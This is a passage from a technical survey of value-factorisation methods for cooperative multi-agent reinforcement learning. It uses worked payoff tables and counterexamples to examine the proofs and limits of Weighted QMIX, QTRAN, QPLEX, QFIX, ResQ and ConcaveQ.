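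A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, which is that plentiful data on the best joint action does not guarantee that the agents will choose it. In the original game with 10.4, an exact fit to the same 95% data still makes both agents prefer C, because C is far better than A when the partner plays B. The fit can give (A, A) almost its true value by raising its estimates of three other payoffs from 10 to about 10.4, which adds very little error.

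Mahajan and colleagues' remedy, MAVEN, makes the agents explore together. At the start of each episode, a higher-level policy draws a shared random variable, and every agent's utilities depend on it until the episode ends. An extra training objective rewards behaviour from which the variable's value can be inferred, so different values lead to different joint strategies. The mixer is still monotonic for any one value, but the team can learn several monotonic fits and choose between them. In a ten-step matrix game, MAVEN reached the best possible total of 13, while QMIX stayed at 10.

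### Weighted QMIX

Weighted QMIX leaves exploration alone and changes how much each joint action counts in the loss. Rashid and colleagues replace the equal-weight projection with

Π_w Q = the monotonic table q that minimises Σₐ w(s, a) (Q(s, a) − q(s, a))².

They propose two choices of weights, both using a constant α between 0 and 1:

- **Central weighting** gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and all others a weight of α.
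- **Optimistic weighting** gives a weight of 1 to every joint action whose value the fit underestimates, and α to the rest.

The four-action penalty game shows how central weighting helps. With equal weights, the projection wrongly ranks A last. With α = 0.1, the error from ranking A first falls from 518.4 to 51.8, because that ranking fits (A, A) exactly and has errors only on low-weight joint actions. Ranking A last now gives a larger error, 150, so the agents choose A.

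The same comparison underlies the proof for central weights. Let Δ be the gap between the best value and the next best, and let D be the largest possible difference between two values. If the greedy joint action is the best one, its fitted value is exact, and the remaining error is less than αD² times the number of joint actions. If another joint action is greedy, the proof argues that the best one must be underestimated by more than Δ, which costs at least Δ². A small enough α makes the first error smaller than the second. It is sufficient that

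α < Δ² / (D² × number of joint actions).

For optimistic weights, the proof uses a table that gives the best joint action its true value and every other joint action a value just below that. These other values are overestimates, so their errors are weighted by α. If a table underestimates the best joint action, that error gets full weight.

### Can one weight work for every joint value?

Rashid and colleagues' theorem states that some α > 0 gives the projection the right maximum "for any Q". The α in the proof depends on the gap and the range of values in the table, so the proof does not show that one α works for all joint values, although the theorem's wording suggests it.

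The order matters in practice because practitioners must set α before they know the values. In the penalty game, α = 0.1 is small enough with four actions but not with 20. With 20 actions, ranking A first gives a loss of 495.1 and ranking it last gives 316.7, so the agents avoid A again. The bound in the proof is even stricter. A predator-prey task with eight agents and six actions each has about 1.7 million joint actions, so the bound would require α below 6 × 10⁻⁷ even if the gap were as large as the whole range of values. Rashid and colleagues used 0.1 in that task and either 0.5 or 0.75 on the hardest StarCraft maps, and found that performance dropped considerably when α was too low.

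For some tables, no α is small enough. Tao and colleagues give an example with three actions per agent, and the following table has the same property:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| **B** | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | −10 | 3 | −10 |

The best joint action is (A, A). For both agents to rank A first, the fitted value of A must be at least as high as that of B when the partner plays C, although the true payoffs are −10 for A and 3 for B. With central weights, this adds 84.5α to the weighted squared error for each agent, or 169α in total.

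If both agents instead rank B first and A second, the fit can keep (A, A) at exactly 10 by raising (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) from 5 to 10. The other values remain exact, so the error is 3 × 25α = 75α. Reducing α shrinks this error and the error from ranking A first in the same proportion, so ranking B first still gives the smaller error. The agents choose (B, B) and earn 5. Optimistic weights lead to the same choice, because they always give raised values the low weight α, and the error from ranking A first is at least as large as before.

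The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that if the best joint action isn't the greedy one, its fitted value must be strictly lower than the greedy action's. In this table, four joint actions tie for the highest fitted value, and the agents' choice depends on how B compares with A when the partner plays C.

### The second critic and the practical algorithm

A heavily weighted fit can give poor values for most joint actions, which would make it a bad source of bootstrapped targets. Weighted QMIX therefore learns a second joint value, Q̂, with no monotonicity constraint. The monotonic part proposes the next joint action, and Q̂ evaluates it:

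y = r + γ Q̂(s′, greedy joint action of Qtot at s′).

Both networks train towards this target, but only the monotonic network's loss is weighted. If the proposed joint action always maximises Q̂, the update to Q̂ is ordinary Q-learning. Rashid and colleagues infer that, if the state is fully observed and values are stored exactly in tables, Q̂ converges to the true optimal values and the agents learn an optimal policy.

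That inference needs the stronger reading of the theorem. Q̂ changes at every iteration, so the same α must work for every resulting table, including those whose two best values are very close. The proof doesn't provide such an α, and the table above shows that none exists in general.

In the practical algorithm, Q̂ has its own agent networks. Their utilities for the chosen actions enter a three-layer mixing network together with the state, and the weights of this network can have any sign. Finding the joint action that maximises Q̂ would require searching all joint actions, so the central version uses an approximation. A sampled joint action receives a weight of 1 if it is the current greedy joint action or if its target y exceeds Q̂'s value for the greedy joint action. All other samples receive a weight of α.

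The optimistic version gives a weight of 1 whenever Qtot is below y. Rashid and colleagues write that this needs no approximation, but their theorem compares Qtot with an expected value, while y comes from a single sample. The difference matters when rewards are random. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability. With α = 0.1, the optimistic loss is smallest at a value of about 8.2, because it weights the good outcome ten times as heavily as the bad one. The agents would prefer this action, whose average reward is 0, to one that always gives 5. Random transitions have the same effect, since they also make y vary.

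### Choosing the weights or changing the data

Weights of 1 and α are a simple heuristic. In *ReMIX*, Mei, Zhou and Lan (2023) instead look for the weights that minimise regret, the return lost by following the monotonic fit rather than the optimal policy. They solve a relaxed version of this problem to obtain a formula for each weight. The weight grows with the size of the underestimate, with how often the current policy would produce the sample, and with a term that depends on the mixer's slopes. Overestimated joint actions receive no weight, apart from a term they treat as negligible.

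Taken literally, that last rule would leave nothing to keep the values of bad joint actions below those of good ones. In the penalty game, a table with 8 in every cell underestimates no joint action, so the rule finds no error to correct, yet the table gives the agents no reason to choose A. Rashid and colleagues prevent this by keeping α positive.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the data instead of the loss. They propose an exploration rule that samples likely optimal actions more often, to correct the underestimation of their values. For an additive learner in the penalty game, the goal would be for each agent to play A more than 37.5% of the time.

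### Reshaping the targets

Wan and colleagues' greedy-based value representation (GVR) changes the target values that the mixer fits. It compares every sampled joint action with the current greedy one. If the sampled joint action is no better, GVR sets its target slightly below the greedy joint action's learned value, whatever its true payoff. Better joint actions keep their true values as targets.

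In their version of the penalty game with a payoff of 6 for (C, C), suppose the agents currently choose C and value that joint action at 5.8. Setting the target 10% below that value replaces every payoff of −12 or 0 with 5.22 and leaves the 8 for (A, A) and the 6 for (C, C) unchanged. This removes the penalties for trying A alone, so an additive learner can move from C to A once ε exceeds roughly 0.5, whereas no ε would be large enough without the reshaping.

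Wan and colleagues prove that under reshaping the best joint action is always a stable outcome of learning, but removing the other stable outcomes is harder. When one agent tries its part of a better joint action, all its partners may need to try theirs at the same moment. The probability of this is (ε/k)ⁿ⁻¹ with n agents, k actions each and exploration rate ε. Giving these rare samples more weight in the loss could compensate, but the weight needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. In one of their examples with four agents, it was about 660.

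GVR therefore stores episodes containing better joint actions in a separate buffer and draws on it for every training batch, so their share of the data no longer shrinks as the team grows. The agents must still find such a joint action at least once, and in Wan and colleagues' matrix games GVR sometimes missed the best one when ε was small. GVR also has to estimate which joint actions are better, and a wrong estimate can make the agents abandon a good choice. To reduce this risk, it accepts a joint action as better only if its return is more than three standard deviations above the average estimate from a group of critics.

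### Stable points

Wan and colleagues studied how the greedy joint action changes the data and how the data then change the greedy joint action. Tao and colleagues extended this idea to every part of a method that depends on the greedy joint action but receives no gradient through it. Weighted QMIX's central weights are another example, since they change abruptly when the greedy joint action does.

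They describe training as a discrete dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next. Here the state is the current greedy joint action, u. Fixing u determines the data frequencies and weights. Training to convergence with those frequencies and weights gives a new greedy joint action, g(u), which becomes the next state.

A joint action is a stable point if this step can return it unchanged. Several fits may be equally good, so Tao and colleagues call a stable point strongly stable if every best fit leads back to it, and weakly stable if only some do. Training may leave a weakly stable point even after finding it. A method is sure to reach and keep the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other is even weakly stable.

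This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can cycle without reaching a stable point. The additive agents in the penalty game, for example, keep swapping A and B under complete refits.

Weighted QMIX fails the condition because there may be no α for which the best joint action is stable. For example, in the table where no weight was small enough, agents that already choose (A, A) switch to (B, B) at the next fit.

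QPLEX fails for the opposite reason. It can keep the best joint action once training finds it, but Tao and colleagues show payoff tables in which two other joint actions are also stable. QMIX easily finds the best joint action in one of these tables. However, Tao and colleagues judge QPLEX by a different standard from Weighted QMIX. They assume that training finds the closest possible fit for Weighted QMIX, but for QPLEX they look for points where gradient descent stops making progress. QMIX can also stop at a worse fit, as it did in the penalty game. The QPLEX result is therefore evidence about training rather than about what QPLEX can represent.

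ResQ (2022) adds a correction to a monotonic table. The correction can only lower values, and it is switched off at the current greedy joint action. Tao and colleagues prove that the best joint action is ResQ's only stable point, but that it is always weakly stable. Their example is the earlier game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal. If the agents already choose (A, A), the monotonic part could be 8 everywhere except for a 9 at (B, C), and the correction could then lower every cell except (A, A) to its true payoff. This fit has no error, but the agents' greedy joint action is now (B, C), which earns 0. A fit that kept (A, A) as the greedy joint action would not have a lower loss.

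### Several rounds of factorisation

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation, does not try to make the best joint action the only stable point in a single fit. Each round only has to find a joint action better than the last. An unrestricted network learns the joint value Q̂, and the first round fits a monotonic mixer to it in the usual way. In every later round, the mixer's target for joint action a is

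max(Q̂(a) − Q̂(u), 0),

where u is the greedy joint action from the round before. Everything no better than u becomes 0, and everything better keeps only its advantage over u.

In the game with 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal, the exact first fit leads the agents to (C, C), which earns 5. Clipping then changes the targets as follows:

| Round 2 targets | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
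| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is monotonic, so an ideal mixer can fit it exactly, and the agents choose (A, A). In a third round all the targets would be 0, so the agents could choose anything. The method therefore stops when a round brings no improvement and uses the previous round's choice.

There are finitely many joint actions, so if each round improves on the last until the best joint action is found, a finite number of rounds is enough. To justify the improvement, Tao and colleagues prove that an ideal QMIX cannot have a stable point at a joint action with the lowest target, unless all the targets are equal. If it did, then with little exploration almost all the data would come from that joint action, and its fitted value would be close to its true target. Every better joint action would have a fitted value no higher than that. A table with the same value everywhere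 except at one better joint action, which had its true value, would still be monotonic and would have a smaller error, so the original fit could not have been the best.

The theorem requires the mixer to find the best possible monotonic fit and ε to be below a limit that depends on the values. Exploration in the fit must also be centralised, so that a random draw replaces the whole joint action at once. If agents explored independently, a better joint action that required two of them to change together would occur with frequency of order ε², while single changes would occur with frequency of order ε. The better action could then carry too little weight in the loss.

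The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement, for two reasons. It shows that training can't settle on a joint action with the lowest target, but training could still switch endlessly between joint actions. The method also compares rounds using Q̂, so an error in Q̂ can make it stop early or accept a worse joint action. Tao and colleagues used three rounds in their experiments and acknowledge that errors in both networks can prevent the method from finding the best joint action.

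Multi-round factorisation also requires agents to have more information when they act. From the second round on, each agent's network takes in the whole team's previous choice, and the decision to stop depends on Q̂, which requires every agent's history. Tao and colleagues accept that the method can be seen as several rounds of communication. In most of their StarCraft tests, Q̂ also received the true state. Agents that all see the full state could each run every round themselves, but under partial observation they would have to share their proposals and histories before every action, which QMIX's agents don't need to do.

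## Mixers that can represent every value satisfying the condition

QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX change how the joint value relates to the utilities, whereas the remedies described so far keep the monotonic mixer and change its data, loss or targets. The three methods are designed to represent every joint value that satisfies the individual-global-max condition, including that of the penalty game, so that fitting one payoff accurately doesn't force errors in others.

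### QTRAN: utilities that form an upper bound

QTRAN learns the team's value in two forms. One is a joint value Q(h, a), from a network with no monotonicity constraint. The other is the sum of the agents' utilities, as in VDN, plus a correction V(h) that depends on the joint history but not on the actions. The two forms don't have to agree everywhere. Son and colleagues require only that the gap

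Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) + V(h) − Q(h, a)

is zero at the greedy joint action and at least zero at every other joint action.

This is enough to make the greedy joint action the best one. Q equals the sum plus V at that joint action and is no higher than the sum plus V at any other. Each agent has already picked its highest-utility action, so no other joint action has a higher sum, and therefore none has a higher Q.

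In the penalty game, the agents observe everything, so V can be zero. QTRAN's learned joint value came within 0.02 of every payoff, while its utilities had these sums:

| QTRAN's summed utilities | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8.00 | 6.13 | 6.12 |
| **B** | 2.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **C** | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The sum for (A, B) is 18 higher than the payoff of −12, but this error is harmless because the sum only has to be largest at (A, A).

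The correction V(h) is needed under partial observation. Suppose each of two agents sees only its own bit, and the best possible return is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise. Without V(h), the agents' highest utilities would have to add up to 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and no sum of one term per agent can produce those values. V(h) can correct the sum because it depends on both bits.

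QTRAN trains with three losses, added together with adjustable weights:

- (y − Q(h, a))², which fits the joint value to the bootstrapped target y
- the squared gap at the greedy joint action
- the squared gap at the joint action the team actually took, but only if the gap is negative

The second and third losses treat Q as fixed, so they change only the utilities and V. The algorithm computes the second loss at the greedy joint action for every sample, whichever joint action the team took, because waiting for the team to take the greedy one would require too many samples.

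The third loss counteracts relative overgeneralisation because it is one-sided. Suppose the joint network has learned the penalty game's payoffs, but both agents prefer B. A sample of (A, A) requires the utilities for A to add up to at least 8, so training raises them. A sample of (A, B), whose payoff is −12, has no effect as long as the sum of the utilities for that pair is above −12. In VDN the penalties lower the utility of A, but here they don't unless a penalised joint action becomes the greedy one.

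An upper bound can be too loose to be useful, though. In the penalty game, utilities of 4 for A and 3.99 for B and C meet both of QTRAN's requirements, but a tiny error would change the agents' choices. Son and colleagues therefore propose a variant with a tighter bound, QTRAN-alt. For any choice of actions by the other agents, at least one of an agent's own actions must have a gap of exactly zero. In a test game with 21 actions per agent, the original QTRAN's sums were nearly the same for all joint actions, while QTRAN-alt separated good joint actions from bad ones more clearly.

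Son and colleagues state that suitable utilities for QTRAN-alt exist whenever the individual-global-max condition holds. Their proof works for two agents but not for three. Suppose three agents choose between A and B, and the team earns 0 if all choose A, −1 if one chooses B, and −10 if two or three do. The sum of the utilities plus V must be at least the joint value when one agent chooses B, so no agent's utility for B can be more than 1 below its utility for A. If agents 2 and 3 both choose B, the sum plus V is then at least −3 whatever agent 1 does, while the joint value is −10. QTRAN-alt requires the two to be equal for at least one of agent 1's actions, so it cannot represent this table, even though the table is monotonic.

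### Are QTRAN's conditions necessary?

Son and colleagues also claim that QTRAN's original conditions are "necessary under an affine transformation". They argue that any utilities satisfying the individual-global-max condition can be made to satisfy those conditions by multiplying the utilities by suitable positive numbers and adding constants. Baisero and colleagues object that this shows only that one such transformation exists, not that the conditions hold for every transformation.

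In the penalty game, if each agent's utilities are 0 for A and −5 for B and C, both agents choose A, which gives the best joint action. With V = 8, the gap at (A, A) is zero, but at (B, B) it is −10 + 8 − 0 = −2, which violates the upper bound. Multiplying the utilities by 0.8 changes them to 0, −4 and −4, which raises the gap at (B, B) to zero.

The objection is therefore correct for any given set of utilities, which can select the best joint action every time and still fail QTRAN's conditions. But it doesn't show that QTRAN can represent fewer joint values. QTRAN can represent a joint value if at least one set of utilities meets the conditions, and it can learn the scale of those utilities. When there are finitely many joint histories and each has a single best joint action, a small enough scale always satisfies the conditions.

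### QPLEX: a maximum and its shortfalls

QTRAN only encourages agreement between the agents' choices and the joint value, through extra loss terms. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, build that agreement into the mixer. They split every value into a maximum and an advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one:

- for each agent, Vᵢ(hᵢ) = max Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) and Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(hᵢ)
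- for the team, V(h) = max Q(h, a) and A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

An advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the penalty game, the joint advantage is 0 if both agents choose A, −20 if exactly one does and −8 if neither does.

The maximum has no effect on which action is best, so the condition restricts only the advantages. In its equality version, it becomes:

A(h, a) = 0 if and only if Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = 0 for every agent i.

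Wang and colleagues give a slightly different list of constraints. At a best joint action, the joint advantage and every agent's advantage must be zero. At any other joint action, the joint advantage must be negative and every agent's advantage must be zero or less. Baisero and colleagues point out that most of this is true by definition. The only real requirement is that each agent's part of a best joint action has an advantage of zero.

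That leaves out half of the condition, because all the agents' advantages could also be zero at a joint action that isn't best. The 2026 journal version of Baisero and colleagues' paper gives an example. Two agents each choose A or B, and the joint advantage is 0 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. This is the matching game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. If each agent gives A and B the same value, all their advantages are zero and every constraint on the list holds. But (A, B), which isn't a best joint action, is then also greedy. The "if and only if" statement rules this case out.

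QTRAN's conditions have the same gap because Son and colleagues treat each agent's best action as unique. In this example, equal utilities also meet the conditions if the tie-breaking rule selects (A, A).

The gap affects the written constraints but not QPLEX's mixer, which computes

Q(h, a) = Σᵢ Vᵢ(h) + Σᵢ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ(h, aᵢ), with every λᵢ positive.

If every agent takes a top-scoring action, the second sum is zero. Otherwise, at least one term is negative and none is positive, so the joint value is lower.

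The Vᵢ(h) and Aᵢ(h, aᵢ) in this formula come from rescaled utilities. For each agent, the mixer multiplies the utilities by a positive number and adds another number, both computed from the joint history. The added number lets the team's best value depend on combinations of what the agents have seen, as V(h) does in QTRAN.

The weights λᵢ depend on the joint action, which lets QPLEX represent joint values that monotonic mixers cannot. An attention module computes each weight by summing contributions from several heads. If every λᵢ were 1, QPLEX would reduce to a weighted sum of utilities, as in the earlier method Qatten.

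Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX covers the whole class by constructing weights for any joint value that satisfies the condition. They divide the joint advantage equally among all n agents, setting λᵢ = A(h, a) / (n Aᵢ) wherever Aᵢ is negative. But an agent whose advantage is zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so if only k agents deviate from their best actions, the formula gives k/n of the required joint advantage. For (A, B) in the penalty game, it gives half of the required −20, so the joint value is 8 − 10 = −2 instead of −12. Baisero and colleagues repeat the formula in their discussion of QPLEX. Dividing by k instead of n corrects the formula, and QPLEX still covers the whole class.

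### What the extra flexibility gained

Wang and colleagues tested QPLEX on a harder penalty game, in which (B, B) and (C, C) each give a reward of 6 instead of 0. All joint actions were equally common in training. QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX learned to choose (A, A), while VDN, QMIX and Qatten learned to choose joint actions with lower rewards.

The monotonicity constraint can explain QMIX's failure in this game, though it could not in the original one. The closest monotonic table has a squared error of 486 if both agents rank A first, but only 344 if they rank A last. Even a perfectly trained monotonic mixer would therefore choose the wrong joint action.

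A second test examined errors in bootstrapped targets, using two states and two agents with two actions each. Only one joint action, in one of the states, earned a reward. Under uniform exploration, the values learned by VDN, QMIX and Qatten grew without limit, while those learned by QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged.

Such growth can happen in a variant of the earlier game, which gives a reward of 1 if either agent acts. In that game, VDN's closest fit values the joint action where both agents act at 1.25 times its true payoff. Now suppose a task has no rewards, continues from the same state if either agent acts, and ends if both wait. The three joint actions that continue the task each have a target of γ times the current estimate of the state's value, and VDN's fit values both agents acting at 1.25 times that target. With γ = 0.99, each round of fitting multiplies the estimate by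 about 1.24, so any positive starting estimate keeps growing although the true value is zero. A mixer that fits the targets closely would multiply the estimate by about 0.99, so it would shrink.

### QFIX: a single positive weight

Baisero and colleagues argue that most of QPLEX's machinery isn't needed to cover the class. Their simpler form is

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) × f(A₁, …, Aₙ) + b(h).

Here w is always positive, b can be any function of the joint history, and f combines the agents' advantages into one number, which must be zero if every advantage is zero and negative otherwise. The sum is the simplest choice for f, but the minimum would also work.

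This form satisfies the condition. If every agent takes a top-scoring action, f is zero and the joint value is b(h). If any agent takes a lower-scoring action, f is negative and stays negative when multiplied by a positive weight, so the joint value is below b(h). The best joint actions are therefore exactly the combinations of the agents' top-scoring actions, as the equality version requires.

The proof that the form covers the whole class starts from any joint value and utilities that satisfy the equality version. Set b(h) to the highest joint value at h. For every joint action where f is negative, set

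w(h, a) = (Q(h, a) − b(h)) / f(A₁, …, Aₙ).

Where f is nonzero, at least one agent has not taken a top-scoring action, so the joint action isn't a best one. The numerator and denominator are then both negative, which makes w positive. Where f is zero, every agent has taken a top-scoring action, so the joint value already equals b(h) and any positive weight works. In both cases the formula gives back the original joint value.

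We can apply the construction to the penalty game by giving each agent an advantage of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, letting f be the sum of the agents' advantages, and setting b = 8.

| Joint action | f | w | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0 | any positive number | 8 |
| Exactly one chooses A | −1 | 20 | 20 × (−1) + 8 = −12 |
| Neither chooses A | −2 | 4 | 4 × (−2) + 8 = 0 |

These values match all nine payoffs exactly.

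The fit reproduces the reversal that no monotonic mixer can represent. When agent 1 switches from A to B, its advantage falls by 1 whatever its partner does. If the partner plays A, the joint value falls from 8 to −12. If the partner plays B, f falls from −1 to −2, but the weight falls from 20 to 4, so the joint value rises from −12 to 0. For a fixed joint action, a higher advantage still means a higher joint value. But switching actions also changes the weight, whereas the test for monotonic mixers assumes that an agent's action affects the joint value only through its utility.

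QTRAN's conditions also fit this form. When f is the sum, the upper bound requires the joint advantage to be at least as far below zero as the sum of the agents' advantages, so w must be at least 1. Halving every utility doubles w, so shrinking the utilities can raise all the weights above 1. QFIX accepts any positive weight, so it doesn't need this rescaling.

### Building on VDN and QMIX

In practice, QFIX sets f to an existing mixer's value for a joint action minus its value for the greedy one. QFIX-sum uses VDN as the mixer, which makes this difference the sum of the agents' advantages, and QFIX-mono uses QMIX. A third variant, QFIX-lin, gives each agent its own weight, as QPLEX does, but omits the rescaling step.

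QFIX-mono doesn't strictly meet the requirement on f, because QMIX's slopes can be zero, so f can be zero even when an agent's advantage is negative. Like QMIX, QFIX-mono therefore guarantees only the inclusion version of the condition. It can still represent every joint value satisfying the equality version, because QMIX can act as a plain sum.

Baisero and colleagues found that an additive version trained much better:

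Q(h, a) = Q_base(h, a) + w(h, a) × A_base(h, a) + b(h), with w greater than −1.

Q_base is the joint value from VDN or QMIX, and A_base is its advantage. This version can represent the same joint values as before, but the network has to learn only a correction to the original mixer. When w and b are zero, the original mixer is unchanged. In some experiments, an extra loss kept the correction small early in training.

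### Ties and approximation

QPLEX and QFIX, like the equality version of the condition, exclude joint values whose best joint actions don't form a product set. In the matching game, for example, if both agents favour A, f is −2 at (B, B) but the joint advantage there is 0. Reproducing the payoff would require a weight of zero, so the mixer can't do it, because its weights can't be zero. If zero weights were allowed, the mixer could represent every joint value that satisfies the inclusion version.

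This makes little difference in practice, because a small positive weight at (B, B), such as 0.0005, gives almost the right value. Wang and colleagues add only 10⁻¹⁰ to QPLEX's weights to keep them positive, so its code could come very close to the right value.

Completeness also requires that neural networks can learn the necessary weights. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem about approximating continuous functions, but the weights in their proof can be discontinuous where an agent's advantage reaches zero. Baisero and colleagues rely instead on a weaker theorem for measurable functions, which include all but pathological cases. If there are finitely many histories and actions, the weights form a finite table, so continuity is not an issue.

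### Weights that see only the state

The mixer's inputs create a bigger gap between theory and practice. In the proofs, the weights and biases can depend on the joint history, but Marchesini and colleagues found that common implementations of QPLEX use the true state instead. The agents' choices remain consistent with the joint value, but Marchesini and colleagues argue that the mixer can no longer represent every value satisfying the condition.

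Baisero and colleagues agree in their main text that QFIX and QPLEX can each represent fewer joint values when their weights depend only on the state. In their appendix they are more cautious, and say only that they could not prove that state-only QFIX can represent every value satisfying the condition.

A small example shows that neither state-only QFIX nor state-only QPLEX can represent every value satisfying the condition. Two agents each see a private coin flip that is not part of the state. Both must wait for one step and then play the matching game, where each agent's policy is to choose A after heads and B after tails. With no discounting, the joint value of waiting is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The condition holds at this step because each agent has only one action. For the same reason, all advantages are zero, so state-only QFIX gives the same value, b(s), for all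 four pairs of coins. State-only QPLEX can add one term for each agent's history, but no such sum gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four pairs. A bias that depends on the joint history can represent these values.

The loss is therefore real, but it doesn't reduce QPLEX to a monotonic mixer. Its weights still depend on the joint action, so Marchesini and colleagues understate what they can do when they describe the weighted advantages as no more expressive than monotonic factorisation. In a one-step game with a single state, state-only weights fit the penalty game exactly.

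If the weights and bias depend on both the joint history and the state, the mixer's values, averaged over the possible states, can again match any joint value that satisfies the condition. Baisero and colleagues prove this with an argument that ignores the state. Before averaging, the values are still restricted in the same way as QMIX's, because the same greedy joint action must be best in every state.

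### When training doesn't find the fit

A mixer that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. In *QTRAN++*, a 2020 follow-up, Son and colleagues acknowledge that QTRAN performed poorly in complex environments such as StarCraft despite its theoretical guarantee, and they attribute this to how it trains. Their changes include a more stable training objective and a less strict division of roles between QTRAN's value estimators.

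QFIX can also get stuck, even in the penalty game. Suppose all joint actions are equally common, the weights and bias can take any allowed values, and both agents currently prefer B. QFIX then cannot assign any joint action a higher value than (B, B). The closest fit approaches a value of 4 for both (A, A) and (B, B), halfway between their payoffs of 8 and 0, and matches the other seven payoffs exactly. Its squared error approaches 32, but an error of zero would be possible if the agents preferred a different action.

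Approaching this fit shrinks the mixer's weight at (A, A) towards zero. That weight also multiplies the gradient from (A, A) to the agents' utilities, so the gradient shrinks too, and the agents can keep choosing B and earning 0. If the weight starts large enough, A's utility may overtake B's before the gradient becomes too small, so the outcome depends on the starting values. Tao and colleagues found similar suboptimal stable points for QPLEX in other payoff tables.

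The implementations of QPLEX and additive QFIX can avoid this trap because they treat the advantages in the correction term as constants when computing gradients. For additive QFIX built on VDN, each agent's utility then receives the same gradient as in VDN, which is scaled by the current error but not by w. In the stuck example, the value of (A, A) is 4 too low and the value of (B, B) is 4 too high, so training raises both agents' utilities for A and lowers those for B. If the weights and bias keep up with these changes, the agents eventually switch to A.

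Baisero and colleagues report that this change improves performance significantly but that nobody fully understands why. They suggest that the change stops very small or very large weights from distorting the gradients, which fits the penalty game example. However, the agents' updates no longer follow the true gradient of the loss, so an update can make the fit worse, and training is not generally guaranteed to reach the best joint action.

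## What goes wrong when the mixer is not monotonic

QTRAN, QPLEX and QFIX each keep a mechanism that links the agents' separate choices to the joint value. A simpler way to gain flexibility is to remove the absolute values from QMIX's hypernetworks, so that the mixer's weights can be negative. This mixer can fit any payoff table, but even a perfect fit no longer guarantees that each agent ranks its own actions correctly.

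### Four perfect fits of the penalty game

Suppose each agent gives A one utility and gives B and C another, with 1 for whichever it prefers and 0 for the rest. There are four combinations of preferences, and each has a mixer that reproduces all nine payoffs of the penalty game:

| Agent 1 prefers | Agent 2 prefers | Mixer | Payoff to greedy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 32q₁q₂ − 12q₁ − 12q₂ | 8 |
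| A | B and C | 20q₁ + 12q₂ − 32q₁q₂ − 12 | −12 |
| B and C | A | 12q₁ + 20q₂ − 32q₁q₂ − 12 | −12 |
| B and C | B and C | 8 − 20q₁ − 20q₂ + 32q₁q₂ | 0 |

In the bottom row, A has a utility of 0 for both agents. The mixer's output is 8 if both choose A, 8 − 20 = −12 if one does, and 8 − 40 + 32 = 0 if neither does. The joint value is correctly highest when both choose A, but each agent chooses the action with the highest individual utility, so both avoid A and the team earns 0. A network with one hidden layer and weights of either sign can approximate any of these mixers arbitrarily closely.

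All four fits have a squared error of zero, so the loss does not favour the one that earns 8. Under uniform exploration, the outcome is a matter of chance if each agent has its own network and the starting weights are drawn symmetrically around zero. Reversing the signs of agent 1's output layer and of the mixer's weights on agent 1's utility reverses agent 1's ranking of its actions but leaves every joint value unchanged. The original and reversed networks therefore make the same errors on the same data and remain mirror images throughout training. Both starting points are equally likely, so agent 1 is as likely to end with one ranking as with its reverse.

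If A and B are the only actions, all four combinations of rankings are then equally likely. The average payoff is (8 − 12 − 12 + 0)/4 = −4, the same as agents would earn by choosing at random. QMIX prevents this by taking the absolute values of its mixing weights, which rules out the mirror-image mixer with negative weights.

### Targets without a maximum

The error also affects the targets for preceding steps. In the earlier example of a step that leads to the penalty game, the correct target was 7.92, but using the value of the greedy joint action as a shortcut gave 0 because both agents preferred B. If only one agent prefers A, the shortcut gives −11.88, and the team would accept a guaranteed loss of 10 to avoid a game in which it could earn 8.

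These low targets accurately predict the return the greedy agents would get. But Q-learning improves on the team's current behaviour by basing each target on the best available joint action. Without the individual-global-max condition, the target is based on the actions the agents individually prefer, which can be worse than choosing at random.

A search over all joint actions would still find the one with the highest value. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL*, describe this search as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can always do it in a time that grows only moderately with the number of agents. They also tested QMIX with only the absolute values removed, and it failed on almost all of their StarCraft tasks.

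### Searching one agent at a time

ConcaveQ, Li and colleagues' non-monotonic method, replaces the full search over joint actions with one that starts from the greedy joint action and goes through the agents in turn. For each agent, it tries every action while the others' actions stay fixed, and keeps a change only if the joint value rises. With eight agents and ten actions each, one pass takes 80 evaluations, while the full search takes 100 million.

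The mixer is a concave function of the utilities, so it has no separate peaks on which a search could get stuck. Li and colleagues conclude that their search finds the best joint action. The penalty game is a counterexample. With a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, the concave function

Qtot = min(20q₁ − 12q₂, 20q₂ − 12q₁)

reproduces every payoff. If the search starts at (B, B), changing either agent's action to A lowers the joint value from 0 to −12, so the search stays where it is.

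The surface has a single peak, but the way up is a narrow diagonal ridge. From (B, B), raising both utilities by a small amount t raises the joint value by 8t, while raising only one lowers it by 12t. A search that changes one agent's action at a time can't follow the ridge. If agent 1 moves first, the search reaches (A, A) only when agent 2 already starts on A, as it does in three of the nine possible starting points.

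ConcaveQ's mixer may also be less flexible than its name suggests. Concavity requires non-negative weights in every layer after the first, followed by a final minus sign. Li and colleagues' theorem allows first-layer weights of either sign, but their description of the network makes those weights non-negative too. If that description is taken literally, the joint value can never rise when a utility rises. Reversing the signs of all the utilities would make such a mixer monotonic, so it could not fit the penalty game either. The concave function above needs first-layer weights of both signs.

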